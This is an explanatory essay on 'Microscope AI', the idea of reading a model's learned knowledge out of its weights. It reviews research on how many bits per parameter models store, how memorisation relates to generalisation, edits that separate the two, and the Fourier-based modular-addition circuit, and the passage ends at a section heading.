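# Can what a model has learned be read out of its weights? The compressibility of knowledge and the state of transparency tools

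## The proposal to learn from a model by looking inside it

Microscope AI is a proposal from AI safety research. A neural network trained to predict data ends up holding knowledge about that data, possibly including things no person has noticed. Under the proposal, people would extract this knowledge by examining the network's internals and then act on it themselves, instead of using the network directly, as is usual.

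A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns numbers representing an input into numbers representing an output. Layer after layer of simple units ("neurons") multiply the numbers and add them up. In a predictive model, the output is a guess at missing data, such as the next word of a text or the structure of a protein. The *weights*, or parameters, are the multipliers, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which the network computes afresh for each input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, an article on picturing the insides of image networks, defines them as the combination of neurons "firing in response to a particular input". What a model has learned must lie in the weights, since nothing else that training changes carries over from one input to the next. The activations show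 part of what the model has learned being used.

A *transparency tool* is any method that uses a network's weights or activations, not just its outputs, to find out what the network has learned or how it computes. Researchers also call this work interpretability.

### Why prediction puts knowledge into the weights

A network's weights start as random numbers, and nobody writes facts into them. A training program gives the network a piece of data with part of it withheld, compares the network's guess with the withheld part, adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct answer more probable, and repeats this with the next piece. A network that only memorised its training text would predict new documents badly, because most of their sentences have never occurred before. It predicts better if it captures the facts and rules behind the data, such as that water boils at 100 degrees, that French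 adjectives agree with their nouns, and that a character who dies in chapter two does not speak in chapter nine. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the strong claim that predicting the next word well means understanding the reality behind it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote Sutskever's remark, call this kind of intuition natural but not formal, and then make it exact for some very small artificial worlds. Their data come from hidden Markov models, machines that move at random among a few hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. One such machine emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, and starts again. An observer who gets only the string of symbols has to work out where in the cycle the machine stands. The best the observer can do is to keep a *belief state*, a list of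 probabilities for the hidden states, and to update it after each symbol $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities, each entry of the table $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the machine emits $x$ while moving from one given state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the machine's state and sees "01", the coin flip must come next. If the observer sees "10" instead, the machine is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. In both cases the next symbol has even odds of being 0 or 1, but the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for later symbols.

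Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on the output of a three-state machine whose belief states form a fractal when plotted. The network never received the hidden states. When they fitted a linear map from the 64 activations of its last layer to the correct belief states, the fractal appeared in a flat slice of the activation space. It emerged gradually over training, held up on the 80 per cent of cases they had kept out of the fit, and collapsed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. In a second experiment, the network stored more than it needed to predict the next symbol. The process had 36 belief states, many with identical odds for the next symbol. The distances between the network's internal representations followed the distances between belief states closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the next-symbol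 odds poorly (0.31).

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) also proves a general result for worlds that are finite automata, machines with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which symbols may follow in each. A model has recovered the automaton if and only if it always gets the permitted next symbols right. A sequence is permitted exactly when each of its steps is, so a model that makes no errors on single steps makes none on sequences of any length, and the proof counts a state as recovered when the model gets the permitted sequences right. The proof requires perfect prediction and concerns only the model's behaviour, so it leaves open where the network stores the automaton and how legible the stored form is.

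Both gaps matter for reading out a model's knowledge. On legibility, *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-word predictor need not have a belief state in its last layer. This fits what Shai and colleagues saw in their 36-state case, where the belief states appeared only when they pooled the activations of every layer. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that works through a sequence one step at a time, on walks across a grid towards a target. The two kinds predicted equally well but differed in how easily they could be read: the transformers had a stage from which a simple linear readout recovered a map of the grid, while the recurrent networks did not keep that map as a separate stage.

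*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the trajectories accurately, but probing them revealed no Newtonian mechanics. The paper concludes that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and that explanatory structure has to come from the training process because nobody can extract it afterwards. The warning seems right, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the paper also reports that researchers have found features in protein models that match known binding sites. Learning to predict does put regularities into the weights, but some of them will be rules of thumb that fit the data rather than the law that produced it.

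### Microscope AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the standard statement of the proposal, which has two steps.

1. Train a predictive model on data that you want to understand, and use transparency tools to verify that it is not performing any optimisation, that is, not searching for whatever best serves some goal.
2. Use transparency tools to understand what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

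Hubinger took the idea from Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In 2019 Hubinger had written up Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which uses Google Translate as its example. People ordinarily use Google Translate as a tool for translating sentences. To translate well, the network must hold a great deal of knowledge about the vocabulary, grammar and usage of the languages it handles, and nearly all of that knowledge stays inside the network. The microscope version would be an interface that gave people access to all of it. A linguist might use it to learn how two languages divide up the past tense, without translating anything.

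Olah had been working toward this idea since his essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015), which compared a network to a telescope. The way a telescope magnifies the sky teaches us something about the telescope, but the remarkable thing is what we learn about the stars. In one of the essay's examples, a network had learned to predict which words occur in a given Wikipedia article. When Olah flattened its internal representations into a two-dimensional map, he saw that a few subjects (sport, music, films, species, science) took up a large part of the encyclopedia, which he would not have guessed. Another example taught him something about the network but nothing about English. He mapped the representations of sentences inside an English-to-French translation network and found that they grouped mainly by their first word. He thought one likely reason was that the network was about to produce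 its first French word and held the information it needed for that.

Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) approaches the idea from interface design. It contrasts using the computer as an oracle, to which people hand over their thinking, with using it as a source of new concepts to think with. Its main example is a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which can rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter from 40 numbers instead of 4,096. To make a letter bolder, the program averages the 40 numbers over some bold fonts, subtracts their average over some ordinary fonts, and adds a little of the difference to the letter's own numbers. Thickening the strokes alone would soon fill in the hole in a capital A, but the network also lowers the crossbar, which keeps the hole open, as professional type designers do for legibility.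 The network had learned a real design principle from examples, but the principle was "merely implicit in the model", and Carter and Nielsen had to put it into words themselves by looking at the pictures. The name "microscope AI" came a little later, from Olah's colleague Nick Cammarata.

The safety motive is to avoid building agents, systems that act in the world to pursue goals. Many of the worst fears about advanced AI concern them, and Olah thought that people worried about safety had accepted too readily that agents were the only thing to build. A model that people inspect but never allow to act removes much of the danger. Some danger may remain, so the first step includes a check for optimisation. Hubinger doubts that modelling and optimising can be cleanly separated, because a model of the world that can identify the best action for someone in a given situation is probably running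 some kind of search to find it.

Few of the proposal's supporters expected microscopes to compete with agents. Olah generally agreed that they were unlikely to, and Hubinger called this "perhaps the biggest question mark". Giving people better information might be enough where decisions are few and important, as in running a company or directing research, but not for fine motor control or for thousands of small decisions an hour. Hubinger also left open a separate question about extraction. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, suggested to him that powerful predictors would be affordable to train, but he did not know "how competitive the process of extracting what those predictors have learned will be". He expected the answer to depend heavily on the tools. Five years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) listed some working cases,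 including chess concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters. It added that most scientists still cannot do this, because it takes expertise in machine learning, in interpretability and in the subject itself.

### Asking, watching activations, reading weights

Asking a model what it knows is easier than looking inside it, and a language model answers in plain words. But people ask only the questions that occur to them, so asking is a poor way to find what nobody has noticed. The answers can also omit or contradict what the weights hold. Sharkey and colleagues similarly argue that no finite set of behavioural safety tests fully captures a system, because some of its behaviour may appear only in circumstances that nobody foresaw.

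A researcher can instead feed the network chosen inputs and record the activations. This can reveal information that never reaches the output, as it did with the belief states. But according to the *activation atlas* article, a picture of activations shows "only how the network sees a single input". Using more inputs helps, but the method still misses any knowledge that none of them activates.

Ordinary data can also mislead when two things usually appear together. Sharkey and colleagues note that some image networks identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. If nearly every photograph of a fish in a collection also shows fingers, a researcher looking at the photographs that activate a neuron cannot tell whether it responds to the fish or the fingers. *Feature Visualization* describes one remedy, which is to generate artificial images by adjusting the input until the neuron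 responds strongly. This helps separate what causes the response from what merely accompanies it.

All of a model's weights are available before any input arrives. Reading them is the only method that could show people everything a model has learned even if they do not know what to ask. It could also establish that a model lacks certain knowledge, which no amount of questioning would prove. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if researchers could identify every component of a network, even rough descriptions might let them recognise that none relates to biological weapons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claims that the weights contain meaningful algorithms, which can be found by studying the connections between neurons.

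A single weight gives only the strength of one connection. The connection's role depends on what the neurons at either end do, which in turn depends on other weights. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that a direct picture of the weights feeding a neuron reveals little about what they do in the larger model. Interpreting weights therefore requires some account of what the neurons respond to. That account normally comes from activations, so the interpretation again depends on the chosen inputs.

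### What has to be true for it to work

The proposal rests on an assumption that is easy to take in one gulp, and it is better to split it into three claims.

- (a) Some description much shorter than the weights keeps the useful part of what the model has learned.
- (b) People can understand that description.
- (c) Transparency tools can find it, and can show that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network actually computes.

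Any of these can fail while the others hold. The hope behind (a) is that knowledge in a network can be summarised as it often is in physics. Carter and Nielsen observe that a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, describe much of the behaviour of some 10²³ molecules. But plenty of knowledge can't be summarised this way. A telephone directory follows no general rule, so a model that had learned one would have to store the entries more or less one by one.

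A short description isn't necessarily easy to understand, either. The 40 numbers that describe a letter are a hundredth as many as its pixels, but nobody could read the rule about the hole in the A from them, because that rule is in the weights that turn the numbers back into a picture. Olah was fairly hopeful about (b). He thought a network could in principle be turned back into code that people can follow, though there might be a gigantic amount of it. Even so, he expected the concepts inside models to become clearer only up to about human level, and beyond that to stay crisp but become alien.

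As for (c), a short and readable description can be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. A common validation test is *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting part of the network, for example by setting a neuron's activation to zero, and running the same inputs again to see what changes. If the network stops recognising fish when a researcher ablates the supposed fish neuron, then its recognition of fish depends on that neuron. But the neuron could still respond to fingers rather than fish. To find out, the researcher would have to try a photograph of a hand with no fish in it.

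## How much knowledge a model stores, and which kinds compress

A trained language model stores both rules, which can be compressed a great deal, and arbitrary facts, like the entries in a telephone directory, which can't. Several groups have tried to measure in bits how much a model stores.

### Counting facts in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking out one of $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a coin flip takes one bit and a day of the week about 2.8. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store that text using the model. If the model gives probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next, a code built on the model can record that word in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit when $p = 1/2$ and zero when $p = 1$.

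Nobody knows how many bits of fact a page of Wikipedia contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got round this by inventing people. Each person has a name, a pronoun and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. A program drew nearly all of these at random from lists of known length, so the cost of one person's details follows directly:

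$$\log_2(12\cdot 28\cdot 200)+\log_2 200+\log_2 300+\log_2 100+\log_2 263+\log_2 2\approx 48\ \text{bits}$$

The terms stand for birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. The name adds about a dozen more bits if there are 100,000 people and 160 million possible names. Working city is missing from the sum because the program didn't draw it at random. Everyone works in the city where their employer has its headquarters, so once a model has stored the headquarters of 263 employers, it can work out the city for any number of people. A model has to store birth city separately for each person, because nothing else about a person predicts it.

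Allen-Zhu and Li turned the details into English using 50 sentence templates for each attribute, reshuffled each time so that a model almost never trained on the same paragraph twice. They trained networks from random weights on up to 20 million such people. They then used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must store to perform that well, and divided this by its number of parameters. For example, a network with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits stores 2.2 bits per parameter.

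Networks of many sizes, depths and widths stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They came close to this figure even without feed-forward blocks, which is where many researchers look for facts. This was not word-for-word memory, since other experiments by the same two researchers had shown that a model can use such facts to answer questions in new wording.

A network reaches the 2-bit capacity when each fact appears about 1,000 times in its training text, in any wording. At 100 appearances, capacity falls to 1 bit. Junk text can reduce it much further. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold, although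 the training did not explain the marker.

Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the trained weights to fewer digits. Rounding to 8 bits per weight lost no knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge from about 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A full network therefore uses about a quarter of the space in its 8-bit weights for facts. If those facts are arbitrary, any description that keeps all of them must be at least about a quarter as long as the 8-bit weights.

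Their best-known inference, that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, is less certain than their other findings. They compare a capacity of 14 billion bits with about 20.5 billion words of text. They "believe" the text contains fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word, but they did not measure this.

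### Memorising and generalising

Biographies have some structure, if only the grammar of their sentences. To eliminate structure, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-2-style networks on strings of 64 symbols, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each symbol takes 11 bits to write down, and each string takes 704. Because the strings have no pattern, a network can predict one only if it has stored it. To measure how much a network had stored, they subtracted the bits needed to write down the strings with the network's help from the bits needed without it.

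With small training sets, networks with enough capacity memorised everything. As the sets grew, the total amount memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at around 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. Strictly speaking, these figures are lower bounds, because training isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights.

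Real text is harder, since a network can complete a sentence without ever having seen it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and prints the 31-digit answer. A model that reproduces the digits may have memorised them, or it may be able to multiply. Their solution is to bring in a second, reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language, and to credit the first model only with the bits it saves beyond that:

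$$\text{memorised bits}=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If the reference model can already work out the digits, the fraction is close to one and the number of memorised bits is close to zero. What counts as general knowledge therefore depends on the reference model. For real text, the reference was either a network of the same size trained on all the data or a larger one.

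By this measure, networks trained on web text memorised particular passages until they reached capacity. Their predictions on new text got worse just before that point, then began to improve when the training set outgrew their capacity and the memorised bits per passage fell. Morris and colleagues mention one theory of why predictions improved: a network that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and the shared information carries over to new text. When the training set was large enough, the networks could complete passages from it no more often than passages outside it, and the remaining successes came from generalisation.

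Today's models are far past the crossover, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to find rules in the weights. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, so most of the detail in its training text can't be in its weights.

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter each apply to a particular kind of data and way of training, so they don't conflict. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of small transformers, and finds 0.78 bits per parameter. It seems well established that storage grows in proportion to model size, but the number of bits per parameter is uncertain by a factor of four or five.

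### Facts that no rule can save

To find out how real models handle arbitrary facts about the world, rather than invented people or random strings, Bojie Li (not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu) wrote 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't derive from anything else (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, 2026). One of his examples is the year a hacking contest at a Chinese university began, 2014. However intelligent a model is, it can't work out that year if it has never read it.

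He estimates that such a fact takes about 9 bits to store. Someone who knows only that an institution dates from between 1500 and 2025 has some 525 years to choose from, and $\log_2 525$ is just over 9. Background knowledge can reduce the number of bits. A computer hacking contest can't date from the eighteenth century, for example, and every halving of the plausible range saves one bit. Institutions also cluster in recent centuries, so 9 bits is probably too high as an average. But background knowledge can only narrow the range so far. The founders could as easily have started in 2013 as in 2015, so the model has to store the remaining information separately for each institution.

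Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. The easiest questions came mostly from a language model. The harder ones came mostly from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists, where a model had to give the person's subfield and name something connected with their work, such as a paper or a co-author. Li removed questions that could be answered by applying a rule.

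Li then tested 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation between models (R² = 0.910). The fit is this close partly because the six models that define the tiers increase in size by large multiples, which favours a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Li acknowledges a circularity for these six models, though the fit predicted models almost as well when he left each one out in turn.

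Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Across 30 pairs of models with and without this step, reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones. Reasoning seems to help a model find facts it has stored, but it can't supply missing ones.

#### Skills get denser and facts don't

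New models store about as many obscure facts as older models of the same size. According to a published trend called the densing law, the capability developers get from each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this held for facts, a model of fixed size should gain about 1.3 points a month on Li's questions. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, with a margin of error that includes zero.

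Models of a fixed size have improved much faster on tests that reward reasoning than on tests of short facts. They gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with harder questions than its predecessor, MMLU. On SimpleQA, which tests short facts, they gained 0.03. These rates are based on scores that the developers published themselves, for 30, 25 and 10 models respectively, so the exact values are unreliable, but the gap between the two kinds of test is very wide.

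Li's explanation is that procedural skill compresses and facts do not. A procedure for parsing a sentence or checking an argument applies to many cases, and better training can find a more compact version of it, which isn't possible for a list of founding years. This account predicts the flat line, but the line doesn't prove that models have reached their storage capacity. It could also be flat because developers compete on reasoning tests and have little reason to teach a model when a minor bridge opened.

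#### How far to trust the probes

The study is a preprint by one author, who says he and a coding agent produced the first version in about four days, without outside review. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran it in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that, contrary to the paper's description, the code raised negative scores to zero within each tier. They also found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, many because they named a researcher who shares a name with someone else.

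This greatly affected the estimates that had drawn attention to the paper, which were of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC corrected both faults and got about 1.5 trillion, though they don't put much faith in that number either. Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models. His revised version drops the scoring rule and the questions he found ambiguous, and gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, because it scores a refusal the same as ignorance.

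The trend stayed flat when Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it with allowances for each developer and each model family, without the rung models, and with either scoring rule. The monthly gain was within 0.4 points of zero in every refit. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts, so the result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

#### Which facts get in

An entity's fame is a poor guide to whether a model has stored a particular fact about it. For the most prominent entities in Li's Wikidata questions, models got the name right 73 per cent of the time and the founding year 47 per cent. For obscure ones the two rates were nearly equal, at 30 and 26 per cent. Every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but few give the year it opened. Models recalled the founding years of academic journals more often than the journals' prominence would suggest,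 and those of towns less often, perhaps because much of what people write about a town, such as its weather or football club, doesn't mention when it was founded.

He concludes that the number of documents stating that specific fact is what matters. He didn't observe those counts directly, but the conclusion agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found when they varied the number of repetitions. It also makes reading this part of a model somewhat less appealing, because the arbitrary facts a language model stores best are those people have already written down many times. Anything nobody has noticed is more likely to be in the patterns.

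### Separating the weights that memorise from those that generalise

If rules and arbitrary facts used different parts of the weights, a tool could set the facts aside and leave less of the model to explain. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

The method measures how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in its weights. A direction in weight space is a combination of such changes, made together in a fixed proportion. If the error rises sharply along a direction, the curvature in that direction is high. A single memorised passage has very high curvature in a few directions, because a small change along them stops the model from reciting it. But these directions differ from passage to passage, and a change that disrupts one passage has little effect on the others, so their curvature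 is low when averaged over a large body of text. Directions that serve many kinds of text keep their high curvature in the average. Average curvature should therefore separate mechanisms that many inputs share, where it is high, from material that only a few inputs use, where it is low.

Exact curvature is out of reach for a large model, because the table of values grows with the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation. For a weight matrix $W$ they ran about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and recorded two things: which patterns of activation $v_j$ tend to enter the matrix, with strength $\mu_j$, and which patterns of change $u_i$ in its output most affect the error, with strength $\lambda_i$. They could then rewrite the matrix as a sum of simple pieces and give each piece a curvature score:

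$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j,\qquad \text{curvature}_{ij}\approx\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

They ranked the pieces by score, kept the highest-scoring ones that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. The model had been able to recite nearly all of a set of passages memorised from that data, but after the deletion it could recite 3.4 per cent of them. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the method, recitation fell from nearly 100 to 16 per cent. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

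Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

As one would expect, logic holds up best and recitation worst, with factual recall in between. Recall also depends on how common the fact is. Accuracy on frequent relations, such as a country and its largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive, dropped by 78 per cent. What survives therefore seems to depend on how many inputs use it, rather than on whether it is a fact or a rule.

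The cut damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, which is surprising because a schoolbook can state the rules of arithmetic in a page or two. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

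Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations and can't decide between them. A model of this size may have memorised many individual sums, or it may have precise machinery for calculation that it uses for little else. Either would be a problem for transparency tools. A model doesn't necessarily store a task as a short rule just because one exists, so a faithful account of how this model adds could be much longer than an account of addition.

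A cruder method, which ranks the pieces of a matrix by size alone and needs no data, suppressed recitation about as well in this model, so curvature may not be essential to that part of the result. Curvature did better in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with a tenth of the labels deliberately scrambled. After the edit, the share of scrambled labels that the classifier reproduced fell from 82 to 3.5 per cent, and it gave the true label for two-thirds of those images, even though it had never been shown the true labels. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67 to 72 per cent. The researchers do not claim to have erased anything permanently, and expect that memorised text could return with further training.

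A follow-up from October 2026, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, studies the effect in a simple model, linear regression with many variables. Some of the variables act as a "barcode". They carry no information about the population as a whole but happen to correlate with errors in the labels, so a fitted model can use them to memorise those errors. According to the paper, this kind of editing works only in bulk and can't delete one chosen item. Researchers can currently reduce the memorised material in a model, but they can't extract the rules and read them.

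### How long it would take to read everything

A model with a trillion parameters would hold at most 2 trillion bits of information, or 250 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter, and at most 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. A tool that turned everything in the model into prose, with no repetition or padding, would have at most that much information to express. The largest open model that Li tested has more than a trillion parameters.

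A fast reader manages about 250 words a minute. With six characters to a word, counting the space, that is 25 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the reader takes in some 25 bits a second. Two trillion bits would then take 80 billion seconds:

| Bits per parameter | Most it could hold | Reading time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (random labels, small transformers) | 98 GB | about 1,000 years |
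| 1 (each fact seen 100 times) | 125 GB | about 1,300 years |
| 2 (each fact seen 1,000 times) | 250 GB | about 2,500 years |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 450 GB | about 4,600 years |

The inputs multiply, so an error in any of them changes the answer in proportion. Reading for eight hours a day instead of 24 would triple the time. The assumption of ideal prose matters more. The sample biography in Allen-Zhu and Li uses 333 characters to convey roughly 60 bits of fact, less than a fifth of a bit per character. At that density, the 2,500 years become about 14,000. However, a hundred readers could divide the work, and nobody would want to read all of it.

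The storage figures are also upper limits, because they describe what weights can hold under favourable training. Nobody has measured how much any trillion-parameter model actually holds. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on networks of at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating 50,000-fold. Training on web text is less favourable, since it repeats most facts far fewer than 1,000 times and surrounds them with junk. The weights also have to hold grammar, style and skills, which the counts of facts leave out.

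The part that compresses could be far smaller. In describing the densing law, Li writes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general exams such as MMLU. If so, whatever those exams test fits into 7 billion parameters, and the small model is a shorter description of the skill, though not a readable one. At the same 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter and the same reading speed, everything in the small model would take 18 to 32 years to read, including all the founding dates it has stored.

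## Measuring whether an explanation is shorter than the model

"It predicts the next word" is a true explanation of a language model and only five words long, but it leaves nearly everything about the model unexplained. A fair comparison between an explanation and a set of weights has to charge for what the explanation leaves out. A *two-part code* does this. To describe some data $D$ with the help of an explanation $E$, you write down the explanation and then whatever corrections someone would need to recover the data exactly. The *description length* is the total number of bits:

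$$L_{\text{total}} = L(E) + L(D\mid E)$$

A bus timetable with 109 departures can be shortened to "every ten minutes from six until midnight". If three buses don't run, the description is that rule plus three exceptions. If half the buses don't follow the rule, listing the exceptions takes nearly as much room as the timetable, so the rule saves very little.

The ideal measure would be the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the data, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No program can compute this for all data. If one could, a second program could use it to check all possible texts in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a text that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

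Researchers can show that an explanation is short by counting its bits, but they have no general way to show that a shorter one doesn't exist. When they fail to compress part of a network, that part may be incompressible, or they may have missed a pattern that would compress it.

### Short descriptions that nobody can find

Even when a short description exists, it can be practically impossible to find. Cryptographers rely on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose a telephone company produces each subscriber's number by feeding the name and a secret 128-bit key into such a function. Anyone with the names, the key and a program of a few thousand bits could produce every number in the directory. Training a network on the directory would reveal no pattern, so the network could only memorise the numbers. Someone who could read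 its weights perfectly would recover all the numbers but not the key. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion billion a second would take about 11 trillion years, although checking the right key would take only a moment.

The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, mentions a related case in its essay *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. If a circuit computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, the best explanation of the output is probably that it is random. Real data, such as data on proteins or the weather, may seldom be this hard to explain, because nobody designed it to resist analysis. But the example shows that no tool can be guaranteed to find a short description whenever one exists.

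### A network that adds by turning a dial

One of the most closely studied trained networks is a one-layer transformer that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113 (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 50 + 100 gives 37.

The network receives the numbers as labels, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and chooses the one with the highest score. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and it trained on 30 per cent of them. After about 10,000 passes through these, it began to get nearly all the others right.

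| Part of the network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Embedding (128 for each number and for the "=" sign) | 14,592 |
| Positions in the input | 384 |
| Attention | 65,536 |
| Into the 512 neurons | 66,048 |
| Out of the 512 neurons | 65,664 |
| Output scores | 14,464 |
| Total | 226,688 |

At 32 bits each, the weights take up 7.3 million bits. A plain list of the 12,769 correct answers would take only 87,000 bits, because each answer is one of 113 values and needs about 6.8 bits. The weights are therefore about 80 times as long as the list, and one could not tell from their size that they contain a short rule.

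Nanda and colleagues started with the embedding, which turns each number into 128 activations. They treated each activation as a curve running across the numbers 0 to 112 and applied a Fourier transform, a standard procedure that rewrites any curve as a sum of waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had any real strength, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave of frequency 14 completes 14 cycles between 0 and 113. For each frequency $k$, the network in effect replaces the number $a$ with the pair

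$$\cos(w_k a),\quad \sin(w_k a),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

This pair gives the position of a hand on a dial. At frequency 14, adding one to the number moves the hand by 14/113 of a turn. For the number 50, the hand makes six full turns and stops at 22/113 of a turn, and for 100 it stops at 44/113.

The attention layer and the 512 neurons then combine the two positions according to the school rule for adding angles. With $A$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $B$ for the angle $w_k b$, the rule is:

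$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B)=\cos A\sin B+\sin A\cos B$$

For 50 + 100, the hand now stands at 66/113. The output weights compare this with the position of each possible answer $c$, at the angle $C=w_k c$, using the same rule for a difference of angles:

$$\cos(A+B-C)=\cos(A+B)\cos C+\sin(A+B)\sin C$$

The result is 1 when the two hands coincide and falls as they move apart. The number 37 also sits at 66/113, so it gets the full score of 1. But 45 sits at 65/113 and gets 0.998, so frequency 14 alone hardly separates the right answer from a wrong one. At frequency 35 the hands for 37 and 45 point in nearly opposite directions, and 45 gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 totals about 1.4. The network's scores come close to a weighted version of this sum, with one coefficient $\alpha_k$ for each frequency:

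$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.44 million scores (113 for each question). Nanda and colleagues also tested it by ablation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. They also removed the ten directions that the output weights read from the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The network then did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal odds.

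### What the formula saves and what it leaves out

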